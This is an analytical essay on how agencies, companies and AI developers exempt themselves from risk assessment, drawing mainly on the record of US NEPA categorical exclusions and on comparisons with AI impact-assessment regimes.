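# Self-granted exemptions in AI risk assessment, and what the record of US environmental review shows about them

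## What a self-granted exemption is

A risk assessment is a study, done before an action, of the harm the action might do. Laws and company policies require one for dams and highways, for new drugs, and in recent years for some uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Hardly any of these regimes require a study of every action, since most actions are harmless and studies cost money. Very often, the body that would have to do the study decides whether one is needed. A self-granted exemption is a decision by that body that it need not do all or part of a risk assessment. The term covers evasive decisions as well as sensible ones, such as an agency's decision to skip an environmental study before repainting its offices.

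### How a risk assessment regime works

Such a regime has three steps. The first is the threshold decision about whether a case needs an assessment. If it does, the second is the assessment, in which someone gathers evidence on what could go wrong and how likely that is. The third is the consequence, which varies a good deal between regimes. The organisation may have to add safeguards or abandon the plan, or it may only have to publish its findings and take them into account.

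The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major actions, has the longest record of self-granted exemptions. It has three levels of review. The lowest is the categorical exclusion, a class of actions that an agency has found normally has no significant effect, such as drilling test bores for soil samples ahead of a railway project. The agency writes no environmental study for these actions unless there are extraordinary circumstances, meaning conditions under which a normally excluded action may have a significant effect. In that case, the agency must look at the action again. The middle level is the environmental assessment, a shorter study that ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to do the full study. The highest level is that full study, the environmental impact statement,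 which an agency must write when it can reasonably foresee significant effects.

Most cases never get past the threshold decision. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2014 an estimate by the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that advises agencies on NEPA. About 95% of NEPA reviews were categorical exclusions, under 5% were environmental assessments and under 1% were impact statements. The estimate is rough because agencies do not routinely count exclusions or assessments. *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), from the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental non-profit, sorted 31,508 energy-related reviews from a large public collection of NEPA documents and found that 91% were categorical exclusions. That collection has gaps for some important agencies, so both figures are approximate, but they are similar.

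A threshold decision may also leave little written record. Agencies can apply an exclusion with minimal documentation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025). A bad threshold decision may be one line in a file, which gives opponents much less to read and attack than a long impact statement would. The agency also has to decide before the study that would show whether it was right, so it relies on proxies: the kind of action, its size, and how similar actions turned out.

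The rules for this step changed on 3 December 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades. The bill as introduced in September kept exclusions, assessments and impact statements but changed how agencies choose among them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), one provision would bind other agencies to the lead agency's threshold determination. The lead agency's exemption would then apply to every agency involved in a project.

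AI regimes have the same three steps. Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to follow minimum risk practices for "high-impact AI", and each agency decides which of its uses are high-impact. The EU's 2024 AI Act attaches a long list of duties to "high-risk" systems, but a company whose system falls in a listed high-risk field may conclude that the system is not high-risk. A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger, so the developer both writes the threshold and applies it.

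### Five forms

An organisation can excuse itself from assessment in five ways. The broadest is to exclude a whole class of actions in advance, as agencies do with categorical exclusions. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Agency Categorical Exclusions* gives the usual argument for them, which is that they reduce paperwork and leave more attention for the issues that matter most. Since 2023 an agency may also adopt another agency's exclusion, and the Department of the Interior's *Categorical Exclusions* links to a list of those the department has adopted.

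A self-granted exemption is a broader idea than a legal exemption, because it depends on who decided that no study would happen. It includes categorical exclusions, which a Congressional Research Service report describes as a way for agencies to bypass the two studies. The report also says that categorical exclusions "are not exemptions from the NEPA process", and legally that is right. An agency that applies one is complying with NEPA, whereas a true exemption takes the action out of NEPA's reach.

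Ruling that one case falls outside the rules requires only a judgement about that case, not a class of exempt cases. Before the December 2026 law, a subsection of the U.S. Code headed "Threshold determinations" let an agency prepare no environmental document on any of four grounds: the action was covered by an exclusion, it was not a final agency action, a study would clearly conflict with another law, or the action was nondiscretionary, meaning that the agency had no authority to weigh environmental factors in deciding on it. These questions often have fixed legal answers, but the agency is the first to answer them. A company does the same thing when it reads the EU AI Act and concludes that its hiring software is not high-risk.

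When an agency grants itself a waiver, it accepts that the rule applies but sets a requirement aside in a particular case. Under M-25-21, an agency can waive a minimum risk practice, in writing, for one of its high-impact AI uses. Waivers are the easiest form of self-granted exemption to track, since somebody has to name the requirement and sign the decision. It is much harder for an outsider to count the cases that an agency quietly judged to be out of scope. A fall in the number of waivers therefore proves little by itself, because the agency may have judged the same cases out of scope instead.

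Some exemptions rest on a finding that the risk is low because of promised safeguards. Suppose an agency plans a road through a wetland and predicts serious damage in its shorter study. The agency promises to restore another wetland nearby, concludes that the net effect is therefore not significant, and skips the full study. NEPA practitioners call this a mitigated finding, meaning a finding of no significant impact that holds only if the promised measures reduce the harm. The exemption is partial, since the agency did do the shorter study. It is self-granted because *42 U.S.C. § 4336e* defines a finding of no significant impact as a determination by the agency itself.

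Last, the body can redefine the scope, changing what the rule's terms mean so that fewer cases meet them. Only a body with power over the rule's text can do this. AI developers have full power, since they can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. US agencies have partial power, because each has its own NEPA procedures, and the 2026 bill as introduced would have every agency revise them within 180 days. Revision can also tighten a scope. A marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor's comparable model has weaker ones, is similar. It leaves the assessment in place and relaxes the consequence, but it also lets the developer excuse itself from a requirement.

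### Exemptions that someone else grants

Legislatures also write exemptions. Congress, which wrote NEPA, narrowed its scope to exempt certain microchip factories by declaring that some projects begun before 2025 were not major federal actions. Congress can also write a categorical exclusion into a statute. An agency that creates its own exclusion must find that the actions it covers normally have no significant effect, but the Congressional Research Service points out that this requirement does not apply to exclusions Congress writes. A legislated exemption is therefore not necessarily safer than a self-granted one. It differs in that Congress decides by public vote and would not have had to write the study itself.

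The two kinds overlap in practice, because even when Congress wrote the exclusion, the agency usually decides whether a project fits it. Counts of exclusions can also combine the two. A substitute text for the 2026 law, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), defines a categorical exclusion as a class that an agency has determined, or Congress "has deemed by statute", normally has no significant effect.

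Courts have also excused agencies from writing a separate NEPA document when another statute already requires a process equivalent to NEPA's in procedure and substance, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* explains. The public loses little from this exemption because an equivalent assessment still takes place.

The most common outside authority is a regulator that lifts a duty from the companies it oversees. Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021), in *Unrules*, searched US federal law for the language of such decisions and found about one word that relieves someone of an obligation for every five or six that impose one. They distinguish carveouts, which a regulator builds into the rule, from dispensations, which it grants case by case. A class exclusion resembles a carveout, and a waiver resembles a dispensation. One of their examples is the Food and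 Drug Administration's 510(k) programme, which lets makers of medical devices avoid the full review if their device is "substantially equivalent" to an approved one. Of all recalls of high-risk devices from 2005 to 2009, 70% involved products that had come through this programme. That figure cannot show that the exemption let the wrong devices through unless we also know what share of high-risk devices took the 510(k) route. If that share was about 70%, the recall figure is what one would expect from a route no worse than the full review.

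Outside authorities can err or give in to pressure, but an applicant for a 510(k) clearance has to persuade someone who would not have paid for the longer review. With a self-granted exemption, the body that saves the time and money also judges whether the saving is justified.

### When exemptions go wrong

Exemption creep is the widening of an exemption over time to cases that its original justification did not cover. If an agency excludes small solar farms because its past studies of them found no harm, and ten years later its staff apply the exclusion to medium-sized ones, the exemption has crept. An agency that studied medium-sized farms before widening the exclusion would have a new justification for a new exemption, which is how the system should work.

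Creep can come from how agencies combine exclusions as well as from how staff read them. As introduced, the 2026 bill would let an agency apply two or more exclusions to one action, but not overlapping exclusions that rest on limits of size, acreage or cost. Without that exception, an agency might use two five-acre exclusions to cover a ten-acre project, even though nobody had found that a project of that size was harmless.

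A regime is hollowed out when its rules remain but risky cases regularly escape assessment. Creep doesn't always lead to this, because an exempt class may widen only to other harmless cases. Hollowing out can also happen without creep, if an exemption is badly drawn from the start. "Regularly" has no sharp boundary, and reasonable people will disagree about where it lies.

The share of cases exempted is the obvious measure of hollowing out, but it cannot detect it. Suppose two regimes each consider 1,000 uses of AI, 100 of them risky, and each exempts 850 and assesses 150.

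| | First regime | Second regime |
|---|---|---|
| Uses exempted | 850 | 850 |
| Risky uses among them | 5 | 60 |
| Risky uses assessed | 95 | 40 |
| Harmless uses assessed | 55 | 110 |
| Share of risky uses that escape | 5% | 60% |

The exemption rate alone doesn't distinguish the two regimes, because both exempt 85% of uses. Yet the first catches nearly every risky use, while the second misses most of them and uses 110 of its 150 assessments on harmless ones. Only the second is hollow. Its threshold decisions do better than a lottery, which would have exempted about 85 risky uses, but they still carry far too little information about risk. By the same reasoning, NEPA's 95% exemption rate doesn't show whether its review process is working or failing.

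The first concern is which cases escape review. The Clean Air Task Force found that larger solar projects were more likely than smaller ones to get the higher levels of review, and it takes this as a sign that the Act is working as intended. That is mildly reassuring, but size is only a proxy for harm, and the pattern does not show how many small projects in sensitive places were approved under an exclusion.

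It also matters whether the exempted class is widening, and the overall rate is a poor guide to that too. If the first regime extends its exemption the next year to 50 more uses, 30 of them risky, the share exempted rises from 85% to 90%, which few people would notice, but the number of risky uses that go unassessed rises from 5 to 35.

The remaining test is whether anyone finds the errors. The risky uses are labeled in the table, but in practice nobody has studied the exempted uses, so someone has to go back and look. A modest check would be enough. If an auditor drew 50 exempted uses at random from the second regime and examined them properly, the chance of finding no risky use would be about one in forty, compared with about three in four in the first regime.

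Without such checks, a mistake can last a very long time. Coglianese and colleagues describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency exempted ships from certain water-pollution rules in 1973 because, as an official later said, the agency did not then think the area important. For decades, ships discharged ballast water carrying zebra mussels into the Great Lakes. Here a regulator was exempting others, and the exemption's scope did not grow over time, as far as the account shows. It was wrong from the start, and nobody revisited it. For NEPA, the Clean Air Task Force recommended in August 2026 that every agency publish its decisions to apply categorical exclusions. Until they all do, no outsider can sample those decisions across the whole government as an auditor would.

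## The argument that self-granted exemptions weaken risk assessment

The case against self-granted exemptions is a chain of five claims:

1. The body that decides on an exemption gains from granting it.
2. Assessing costs more than exempting.
3. Outsiders rarely see a wrong exemption.
4. Each exemption becomes a precedent for a wider one.
5. So, over time, risky cases escape assessment.

The first three links would explain why a body exempts too much at any given time, and the fourth would explain why the problem grows. All four are plausible, but each faces a serious objection.

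### Why a body would exempt too much

An organisation that wants to build a road or use new software mostly sees an assessment as a source of delay. *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), by the law professor Andrew Selbst, describes the pressure on police departments. Once a department has paid for crime-prediction software, an unfavourable study means that somebody wasted the money, and that person is probably involved in the study. His later article, *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), argues that firms can weaken assessments without bad faith, because they translate legal duties into the terms they already work in, such as profit and litigation risk. He draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that companies responded to discrimination law with diversity offices and training, which judges then accepted as compliance even where the workplace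 was no more equal.

US agencies have been slow to exempt their own actions from review, which is awkward for the claim that self-granted exemptions weaken risk assessment. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster permitting, complains in *How the White House Can Reform NEPA* (2025) that agencies left to update their own categorical exclusions have let them stagnate. About 99% of environmental assessments end in a finding of no significant impact, yet agencies keep paying for them. Fear of lawsuits may explain much of this. But the 99% figure is hard to interpret, because agencies write the findings themselves and a biased agency would also find no significant impact. A fair test would give the same project files to agency staff and to a panel with no stake in the projects, then count how often the two disagree and in which direction.

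Using an exclusion can take far less work than writing a full impact statement. Staff at some agencies need only an administrative approval to use one, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, while a full impact statement can run to hundreds of pages.

Exempting a project can still take a lot of time and work, though. Critics complain that some categorical exclusions have become slow reviews themselves. Scholars cited by Selbst point out that under EU data protection law, a company may have to do something close to an impact assessment to show that it doesn't need one. Sharon Buccino, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, warns in *Categorical Exclusions: Use and Abuse* that misusing exclusions leads to controversy and delay later. So the claim that exempting a project takes less time and work than assessing it is fairly safe for the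 day of the decision, but less so for the project's whole life. Records of staff hours and elapsed time for exempted and assessed projects, including any time in court, would settle it.

The third claim is that wrong exemptions stay hidden. Buccino writes that agencies do not routinely tell the public when they apply an exclusion they have established. Companies disclose even less. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a comparison of impact assessment regimes by the research institute Data & Society, points out that companies publish their data protection assessments only if they choose to. A decision not to do an assessment is presumably even harder for outsiders to see.

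However, the mistakes that do the most harm may also be the most likely to be detected. Neighbours notice a polluted river, and *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) explains that people harmed by an agency's decision can sue under NEPA. This argument seems right for a dam, but it is much less convincing for software that screens job applicants, since each applicant sees only their own rejection.

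An audit could estimate the chance that a wrong exemption is detected. Suppose an agency has granted 1,000 exemptions, and an auditor examines 100 at random and finds five wrong ones. The agency has then probably granted about 50 wrong exemptions in all, though the sample is small and the true figure could easily be half or double that. If complaints and lawsuits exposed one of them, the chance of detection is about 2%.

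### A simple model

Call the cost of an assessment C, the chance that someone catches a wrong exemption q, and the penalty if they do P. For a case that the body knows to be risky, exempting costs it q × P on average. A body that cares only about its own costs will exempt whenever

C > q × P

Take some invented numbers. An assessment costs $200,000, the penalty is $2 million and the chance of detection is 2%. Exempting then costs $40,000 on average, and the body comes out $160,000 ahead. To deter it, the chance of detection would have to reach C/P, which is 10%. Changing any one of the three quantities can close the gap:

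| Change | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Raise q, the chance of detection | 2% | 10% |
| Raise P, the penalty | $2 million | $10 million |
| Lower C, the cost of assessing | $200,000 | $40,000 |

Moving all three at once takes less from each. Doubling q and P and cutting C by a fifth would be enough.

The model leaves out conscience and professional habit, which push real staff towards assessing. It also treats the penalty as a fixed sum, but under NEPA the penalty depends on the cost of delay. According to *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026), courts can cancel a decision that an agency did not review properly, but they cannot order the agency to do less harm. An agency that loses in court mostly loses time, and it still has to do the study. If D is the cost of the delay, the agency claims the exemption when C > q × (C + D). At a 2% chance of detection, the delay has to cost more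 than 49 times as much as the study, or $9.8 million in the example, for assessing to be cheaper. Delay might well cost that much on a large pipeline, but it rarely would for an office's new software.

### How one exemption leads to another

A real mechanism supports the fourth claim. An agency needs evidence to create an exclusion. Buccino's list of acceptable evidence includes the agency's record of similar actions that had no significant effects, and another agency's experience with a comparable exclusion. The Institute for Progress proposes making the step from record to exclusion nearly automatic, so that a class of actions would qualify if more than 70% of comparable past actions ended in findings of no significant impact.

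The proposal could raise the exempt share of NEPA reviews from roughly 95% to nearly 99%. Environmental assessments make up most of the reviews that are not already excluded, and if 99% of them end in a finding of no significant impact, nearly all the classes they cover would pass a 70% test. The test would also exempt a class in which almost three in ten actions had significant effects, leaving only the check for extraordinary circumstances, which the proposal keeps, to catch those actions. A similar plan, *Redesigning NEPA Regulation to Unleash American Energy*, would also exclude certain projects automatically, including those under five acres.

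The worry about creep applies to exemptions that rest on earlier exemptions, not to those widened on the basis of new studies. Nobody studied the earlier exempted cases, so a clean record may mean only that nobody looked. An exclusion borrowed from another agency falls in between, because the first agency may have had good studies, but only of its own actions in its own locations. A federal court rejected the National Park Service's use of an exclusion for a rule on electric bikes, partly because park superintendents had at most considered the effects on their own parks and never the combined effect.

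Settling the matter would require tracing particular exclusions through their successive wordings and checking what evidence the agency offered each time. Agencies have generally made these changes through public notice and comment, so much of the record should exist.

Even if all four claims are true, the fifth follows only if the exemption widens to cover risky cases and no court, accident or new law narrows it again. *Assembling Accountability* gives another reason to expect trouble. If a law leaves too many exceptions, organisations will reshape their activities to "game" the trigger for assessment. A risky project can then become exempt even though the wording of the exemption hasn't changed.

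Buccino's most striking example is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, television and satellite communications. It excludes all its actions from NEPA review except a short list, such as those affecting endangered species or historic properties. She could find no impact statement from the agency and only one environmental assessment, which it wrote after a federal appeals court required one. Buccino is an advocate, and a count of documents does not measure how much harm the unassessed projects did. The example is also not clearly a case of creep, because an exclusion that covers nearly everything has little room to widen. Proving the fifth claim would take two random audits of the same regime, some years apart, with the second finding a larger share of risky cases among the exempted ones.

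### The case for letting the body decide

The general defence of exemptions is that they let reviewers concentrate on the cases that most need review. The Council on Environmental Quality makes this argument for categorical exclusions, and even Buccino accepts it where agencies use the exclusions properly.

Suppose again that a regime covers 1,000 uses of AI, 100 of them risky, and has enough staff for 150 proper assessments. If the staff had to assess everything, each use would get 15% of a proper study, which might well be too little to find the problem in any risky use. Hiring enough people to assess everything properly would cost $200 million at $200,000 a study, and $180 million of that would be spent on harmless uses. Britain once required an equality impact assessment for every new government policy, according to *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), an article on the regulation of algorithms.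 Whatever the reason, it no longer always does, although the legal duty to consider equality remains.

To include this in the model, let r be the chance that a case is risky and H the harm an assessment would avert if the case is risky. Assessing is worthwhile for society when r × H > C. If H is $20 million, assessing is worthwhile for any case with more than a 1% chance of being risky. Below 1%, exempting the case is the right decision, whoever makes it.

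A self-interested body, by contrast, assesses only when r × q × P > C. With the numbers above, C is five times the largest value the left side can reach, so the body would exempt even a case that was certain to do harm. The two cut-offs are the same only when q × P equals H, meaning that the body expects to pay the full amount of the harm it lets through. Triage therefore justifies many exemptions, but it gives a self-interested body no reason to limit them to harmless cases.

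The other half of the defence concerns knowledge. Selbst's 2021 article accepts that firms will have some discretion under any rule, because they hold the expertise and information on which any assessment of their systems depends. *Assembling Accountability* mentions that outside assessors may lack access to trade secrets and can come to depend on a good reputation with the industry they assess. These points are a strong argument for letting the body being assessed supply the facts and make the first decision, but a much weaker one for leaving that decision unchecked.

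### What writers on AI took from environmental review

Scholars who want impact assessments for algorithms have borrowed heavily from NEPA, but they disagree about who should decide when an assessment is required. Selbst's 2017 article proposes nearly eliminating that decision by requiring police to write an "algorithmic impact statement" before adopting any predictive policing technology. He knew of the criticism that agencies too easily avoid NEPA's full study by issuing mitigated findings, and he thought the design needed the threat of lawsuits over skimpy statements. A rule without exemptions is practical here because it covers only one kind of tool in one kind of agency.

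*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed a scheme for public agencies in general. Agencies would assess their own systems, but they would have to disclose them, take public comments, allow a period for legal challenge and renew the assessment later. The scheme starts with the definition of an "automated decision system", which serves as the threshold for assessment. An agency could still interpret the definition narrowly, but because the list of systems would be public, people could ask why one was missing.

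The usual model for private companies is the EU's data protection law, which requires an assessment when processing personal data is "likely to result in a high risk". The company is the first to judge whether it is. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the British version, in which a company whose assessment shows a high risk must send it to the regulator, which promises advice within three months. This check begins only after the company has decided to do an assessment, so it cannot catch a company that wrongly exempts itself. But regulators can limit companies' discretion by reading the law broadly. Selbst reports that draft guidance from the British regulator treated all automated processing as needing an assessment.

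Canada went furthest towards removing judgement from the threshold. Government departments there answer about 60 questions on an automated system, and the system's score determines which of four impact levels it falls under, each with its own duties. Officials still choose the answers, and Selbst notes doubts about how often departments fill in the form when they should.

*Assembling Accountability* deals most directly with the threshold for assessment, which it calls the "catalyzing event". It warns that a threshold which exempts broad categories will do little to reduce harm. It also warns about regimes in which one institution both proposes a system and judges it. It presents NEPA as the clearest case of separating these roles, because a company applies and a permitting agency decides. That is true when an oil company seeks a permit, but not when an agency builds a road itself. The first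 claim in the chain is much stronger in the second case.

Selbst's 2021 article suggests a graded threshold, which he takes from the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen's work on NEPA. A firm that builds its system in ways that earlier assessments found adequate might skip the full study. The cost of that study, C, then gives firms an incentive to build safely, and lowering C weakens it. A firm would spend up to about $200,000 on a safer design to avoid a $200,000 study, but far less to avoid a $40,000 one. The incentive works only if someone checks that firms qualify. With a 2% chance of detection and a $2 million penalty, falsely claiming to qualify costs $40,000 on average, so a firm that cared only about money would spend no more than that on safety.

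More recent work relies less on the firm's judgement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, discusses thresholds that lawmakers would set in measurable terms, such as the computing power used or the number of users. It calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends a way to update both the metrics and the threshold values as technology changes. A developer has much less room to dispute whether a numerical threshold applies than whether a system is "high risk". Numerical thresholds will go out of date, though, and whoever updates them can also widen the exemption.

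## Categorical exclusions: exempting a whole class of actions

Congress did not mention categorical exclusions when it passed NEPA. CEQ introduced them in its 1978 regulations, which were the only legal basis for most exclusions over the next 45 years. In a note in the *New York University Law Review*, Moriarty was uneasy that CEQ, the office Congress set up to administer NEPA, had created an exception to the duty NEPA placed on agencies. The worry has lost most of its force since 3 June 2023, when President Biden signed amendments to NEPA, which CEQ later implemented in its *Bipartisan Permitting Reform Implementation Rule* (2024). The amendments define categorical exclusions in the statute and confirm that an agency needs neither an environmental assessment nor an environmental impact statement for an action that one covers.

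CEQ then withdrew all its NEPA regulations, effective 11 April 2025. Agencies now work from the statute, their own procedures and non-binding guidance that CEQ issued on 9 April 2026. That guidance replaced a 2010 version, which was also non-binding but mostly explained binding regulations.

### How an agency creates an exclusion

CEQ's chairman, Katherine Scarlett (2026), in *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions*, sets out three steps.

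1. The agency writes a substantiation record, a file of evidence that the class of actions normally has no significant effect. The evidence can be past environmental assessments, impact statements, another agency's exclusion for similar actions, published research or the judgement of experts.
2. It sends the draft exclusion and the record to CEQ, which typically takes 30 days to review them.
3. It announces the exclusion in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and tells the public where to find the record.

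An exclusion should state any limits on size, length or place. A small, obviously harmless class needs only a brief record, and a riskier one needs more.

The Department of Energy (DOE) went through these steps for nuclear reactors after two executive orders of May 2025 pushed it towards new exclusions. DOE's *Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2026) took effect on 2 February, the day it was published, and DOE accepted comments for the next 30 days. DOE explained in a footnote that agencies used to take comments before creating an exclusion, but that this practice lapsed when CEQ withdrew its regulations. The exclusion covers reactor projects from siting to decommissioning. It applies if DOE determines that a project's fuel, design and operating plans sufficiently reduce the risk of a harmful release beyond the site, and that existing rules can deal with the waste. It has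 no limit on power output, and one project may include several reactors.

The evidence in the Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors Written Record of Support* (2026) consists mainly of eight past reviews (six environmental assessments and two impact statements), all of which found no significant effects. The projects ranged from a microreactor producing under 100 kilowatts of electricity to a test reactor producing 300 megawatts of heat. All were for experiments, testing or demonstration, but DOE argues that the fuels and designs make the conclusion hold for commercial power as well.

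Eight reviews that found no significant effects are too few to show that serious effects are rare. Even if 31% of projects in a class had significant effects, a random sample of eight would include none of them about one time in twenty. The sample does make it implausible that most projects in the class are harmful. Most of the eight reviews are also predictions, and DOE's summary mentions operating experience for only one, a test reactor that restarted in 2017. DOE's nuclear safety rules are a better argument. They cap the radiation dose that a credible accident may cause off site, and they apply whether or not anyone writes an environmental study. DOE also cites tests of the fuels themselves.

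### How an agency applies one

Staff first ask whether the action fits the wording of the exclusion. DOE's procedures also set conditions for a whole list of exclusions, including the one for reactors. For example, the project must not threaten to violate safety law or have the potential to significantly harm sensitive resources such as wetlands or the habitat of endangered species.

If the action fits an exclusion, staff look for extraordinary circumstances. If they find none, the review is over. If they find any, they may have to write an environmental assessment or an environmental impact statement, although CEQ now gives them more room to use the exclusion anyway.

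Whether the agency then documents its decision depends on the exclusion. The National Institute of Standards and Technology drafted 18 exclusions in its *Record of Substantiation of Proposed New National Environmental Policy Act Categorical Exclusions* and marked eight as needing documentation. Staff could mow lawns and wash windows without documentation, but would need it to put up a building on up to an acre of previously disturbed ground. The Department of Energy goes further than most agencies and posts its determinations online. It also keeps a separate public list of those it makes under the reactor exclusion, so outsiders will be able to see which projects that exclusion covers.

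### What CEQ changed between 2010 and 2026

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2010) differs from Scarlett's on seven points that bear on how far exclusions can spread.

| Point | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment on a new exclusion | Required | Optional |
| Review of old exclusions | At least every seven years | No schedule |
| Meaning of "normally" | Not defined | "Considerably more often than not" |
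| Past findings of no significant impact | Agency must check them against results | Agency considers results if available |
| Several exclusions for one action | Not for parts of a larger action | Allowed, with one written decision on the whole |
| Extraordinary circumstances | Agency may still exclude, if its own procedures allow | Same, and it may change the project to avoid the harm |
| Another agency's exclusion | Usable only as evidence | Agency may adopt it |

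Public comment on a new exclusion is outsiders' main chance to object, since agencies rarely announce each later use. Scarlett tells agencies that NEPA doesn't require public comment, though other laws may. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions*, warns that skipping it may create a litigation risk for the agency and for companies that rely on the exclusion.

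The new reading of "normally" is the largest change on paper. In 2010 CEQ told agencies to consider narrowing or deleting an exclusion if it turned out to cover actions with potentially significant effects "with some regularity". Scarlett gives no percentage for "considerably more often than not", but a class in which three-quarters of actions are harmless would arguably qualify. That is close to the 70% cut-off in the Institute for Progress's proposal. Under both, only the check for extraordinary circumstances would be left to catch the harmful cases.

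CEQ loosened that check too. In 2010, an extraordinary circumstance was one in which an action "may have" a significant effect. Scarlett's test is whether the action is "likely to have" a reasonably foreseeable significant adverse effect. A project with a one-in-three chance of serious damage would meet the older test, but arguably not the newer one. The two changes compound, because the check matters most when the class contains many harmful actions.

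Part of the loosening came from Congress. The 1978 definition covered actions that do not "individually or cumulatively" have a significant effect. The 2023 amendments left those words out, so the definition itself no longer gives an agency that approves a thousand small projects in one valley a reason to add up their effects.

The rule on using an exclusion despite extraordinary circumstances changed much less than critics might assume. The Council on Environmental Quality had agreed in 2010 that the presence of, say, an endangered species need not force a study, because the decision depended on the likely impact on the species. The 2022 edition of its regulations let an agency exclude an action despite such circumstances if something lessened the impact enough. Individual agencies could be stricter, and still can. In its *DOI and Bureau Categorical Exclusions* (2022), the Department of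 the Interior told its staff to prepare further analysis whenever any listed circumstance applied. One agency's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations lists, as an extraordinary circumstance, a reasonable likelihood of setting a precedent for future actions with potentially significant effects. This guards unusually directly against the gradual spread of exemptions, because staff must consider future cases as well as the present one.

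Combining exclusions is a greater departure. CEQ had worried about segmentation, the practice of splitting a large project into parts that each look harmless. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Forest Service could not combine two exclusions for one project, although Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Ninth* (2024) suggests that the judges overlooked the 2023 amendments. Scarlett gives a mild example, in which a project approval fits one exclusion and a related land purchase fits another. She also tells agencies to write a single determination on the whole project. That answers the worry about segmentation if staff consider the combined effects, which neither exclusion's substantiation record will have covered.

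In 2010, CEQ called for periodic review of exclusions because technology changes. It cited the Macondo oil well, for which regulators had relied on exclusions from the 1980s, before deepwater drilling was common. The seven-year schedule gave agencies an occasion to look for harm, whether or not they kept to it. Scarlett's examples of when an agency might revise or remove an exclusion include ambiguous wording, changes in the agency's legal powers, exclusions that nobody uses, and experience that supports a wider scope, but not evidence of harm.

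### How exclusions spread

Agencies base most new exclusions on past findings. Scarlett encourages them to search their environmental assessments for classes of action that repeatedly received findings of no significant impact. Agencies also did this before 2026, but at the time CEQ required them to confirm, through monitoring or other evidence, that those findings had proved correct. Scarlett now says such data is useful if available, and adds that the guidance doesn't require agencies to collect it.

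Mitigated findings also count as evidence if the agency writes the promised measure into the exclusion. If a past project was harmless only because it took place at a certain time of year, the exclusion should cover only projects at that time. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on staff noticing which measures prevented harm, perhaps years after someone else wrote the finding.

Agencies may later widen an exclusion. Scarlett accepts an agency's experience of applying an exclusion as support for raising or removing a numerical limit, such as "no more than 20 miles in length", but says a wider scope may need a fuller record. Without one, an absence of recorded problems may again mean only that nobody checked for them.

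Section 109, which the 2023 amendments added to NEPA, lets an agency adopt another agency's exclusion. In 2010, CEQ had told agencies that they could not rely on another agency's exclusion to skip a study of their own actions. They could cite it as evidence but had to create their own. Under Section 109, the adopting agency finds a suitable exclusion in another agency's procedures, consults that agency on whether the new use is appropriate, tells the public which exclusion it plans to use, and documents the adoption. It need not consult CEQ. Scarlett advises agencies to adopt an existing exclusion where one fits before writing a new one, and not to require public comment on the adoption because, in Scarlett's view, requiring comment would interfere with what Congress intended.

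The Department of Energy's *Notice of Adoption of U.S. Department of Agriculture Categorical Exclusions* (2026) is a worked example. On 16 June DOE took over two exclusions that the Department of Agriculture had written for its rural development programmes. One of them covers power lines:

- below 69 kilovolts, of any length;
- below 230 kilovolts, up to 25 miles;
- at 230 kilovolts or more, up to three miles, if the line does not connect major new power plants to the grid.

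The other exclusion covers small building works on up to ten acres. It is limited to works "for rural development purposes", yet DOE plans to use it for maintenance headquarters and storage yards on its own transmission system. The notice does not discuss whether the phrase still restricts the exclusion. The two departments had consulted about ten months earlier, in August 2025, and discussed how Agriculture had used the exclusions in practice. DOE also promised to document every use, post it online and apply its own check for extraordinary circumstances. The promise to post every use goes beyond what CEQ asks, since Scarlett does not expect agencies to tell the public each time they apply a borrowed exclusion.

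An agency can borrow exclusions from agencies with very different missions. NASA (2026) adopted exclusions from the Forest Service, the Army, the Air Force, the Navy and the FBI, among others, effective 18 February. It reasoned that the actions were of the same nature and scope as those the original agencies had reviewed. The actions may well be similar even where their surroundings differ. The environmental law group Earthjustice raised a related objection to a 2025 Department of Agriculture rule that let the department's branches use dozens of exclusions they had not established themselves.

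If the original agency later narrows or drops the exclusion, the borrower may keep the old version as long as its rationale remains valid. That condition should stop borrowers from using an exclusion that the original agency dropped after finding damage. However, the borrower decides whether the rationale still holds, and the guidance includes no step for the original agency to warn borrowers. A borrower can therefore keep using a faulty exclusion after the original agency has corrected it.

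The Department of Energy (DOE) already expects other agencies to borrow the reactor exclusion. DOE's nuclear safety rules apply to its own facilities and would not automatically bind those agencies. DOE suggests that a borrowing agency could choose to require compliance with the rules or explain how other standards give the same assurance. The rules are the strongest part of the case for the exclusion, so an agency that adopted it without an equivalent would have a much weaker case.

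These changes have political as well as administrative causes. The lawyer Stacey Bosshardt (2025), in *Categorical Exclusions Bring New NEPA Litigation Risks*, links them to executive orders on nuclear energy, digital infrastructure and commercial space, which encouraged agencies to create, adopt and use exclusions. The reactor exclusion followed directly from the nuclear orders. The effect on data centres is harder to trace. It is partly indirect, because data centres need a lot of electricity, and exclusions for reactors and power lines could speed up its supply.

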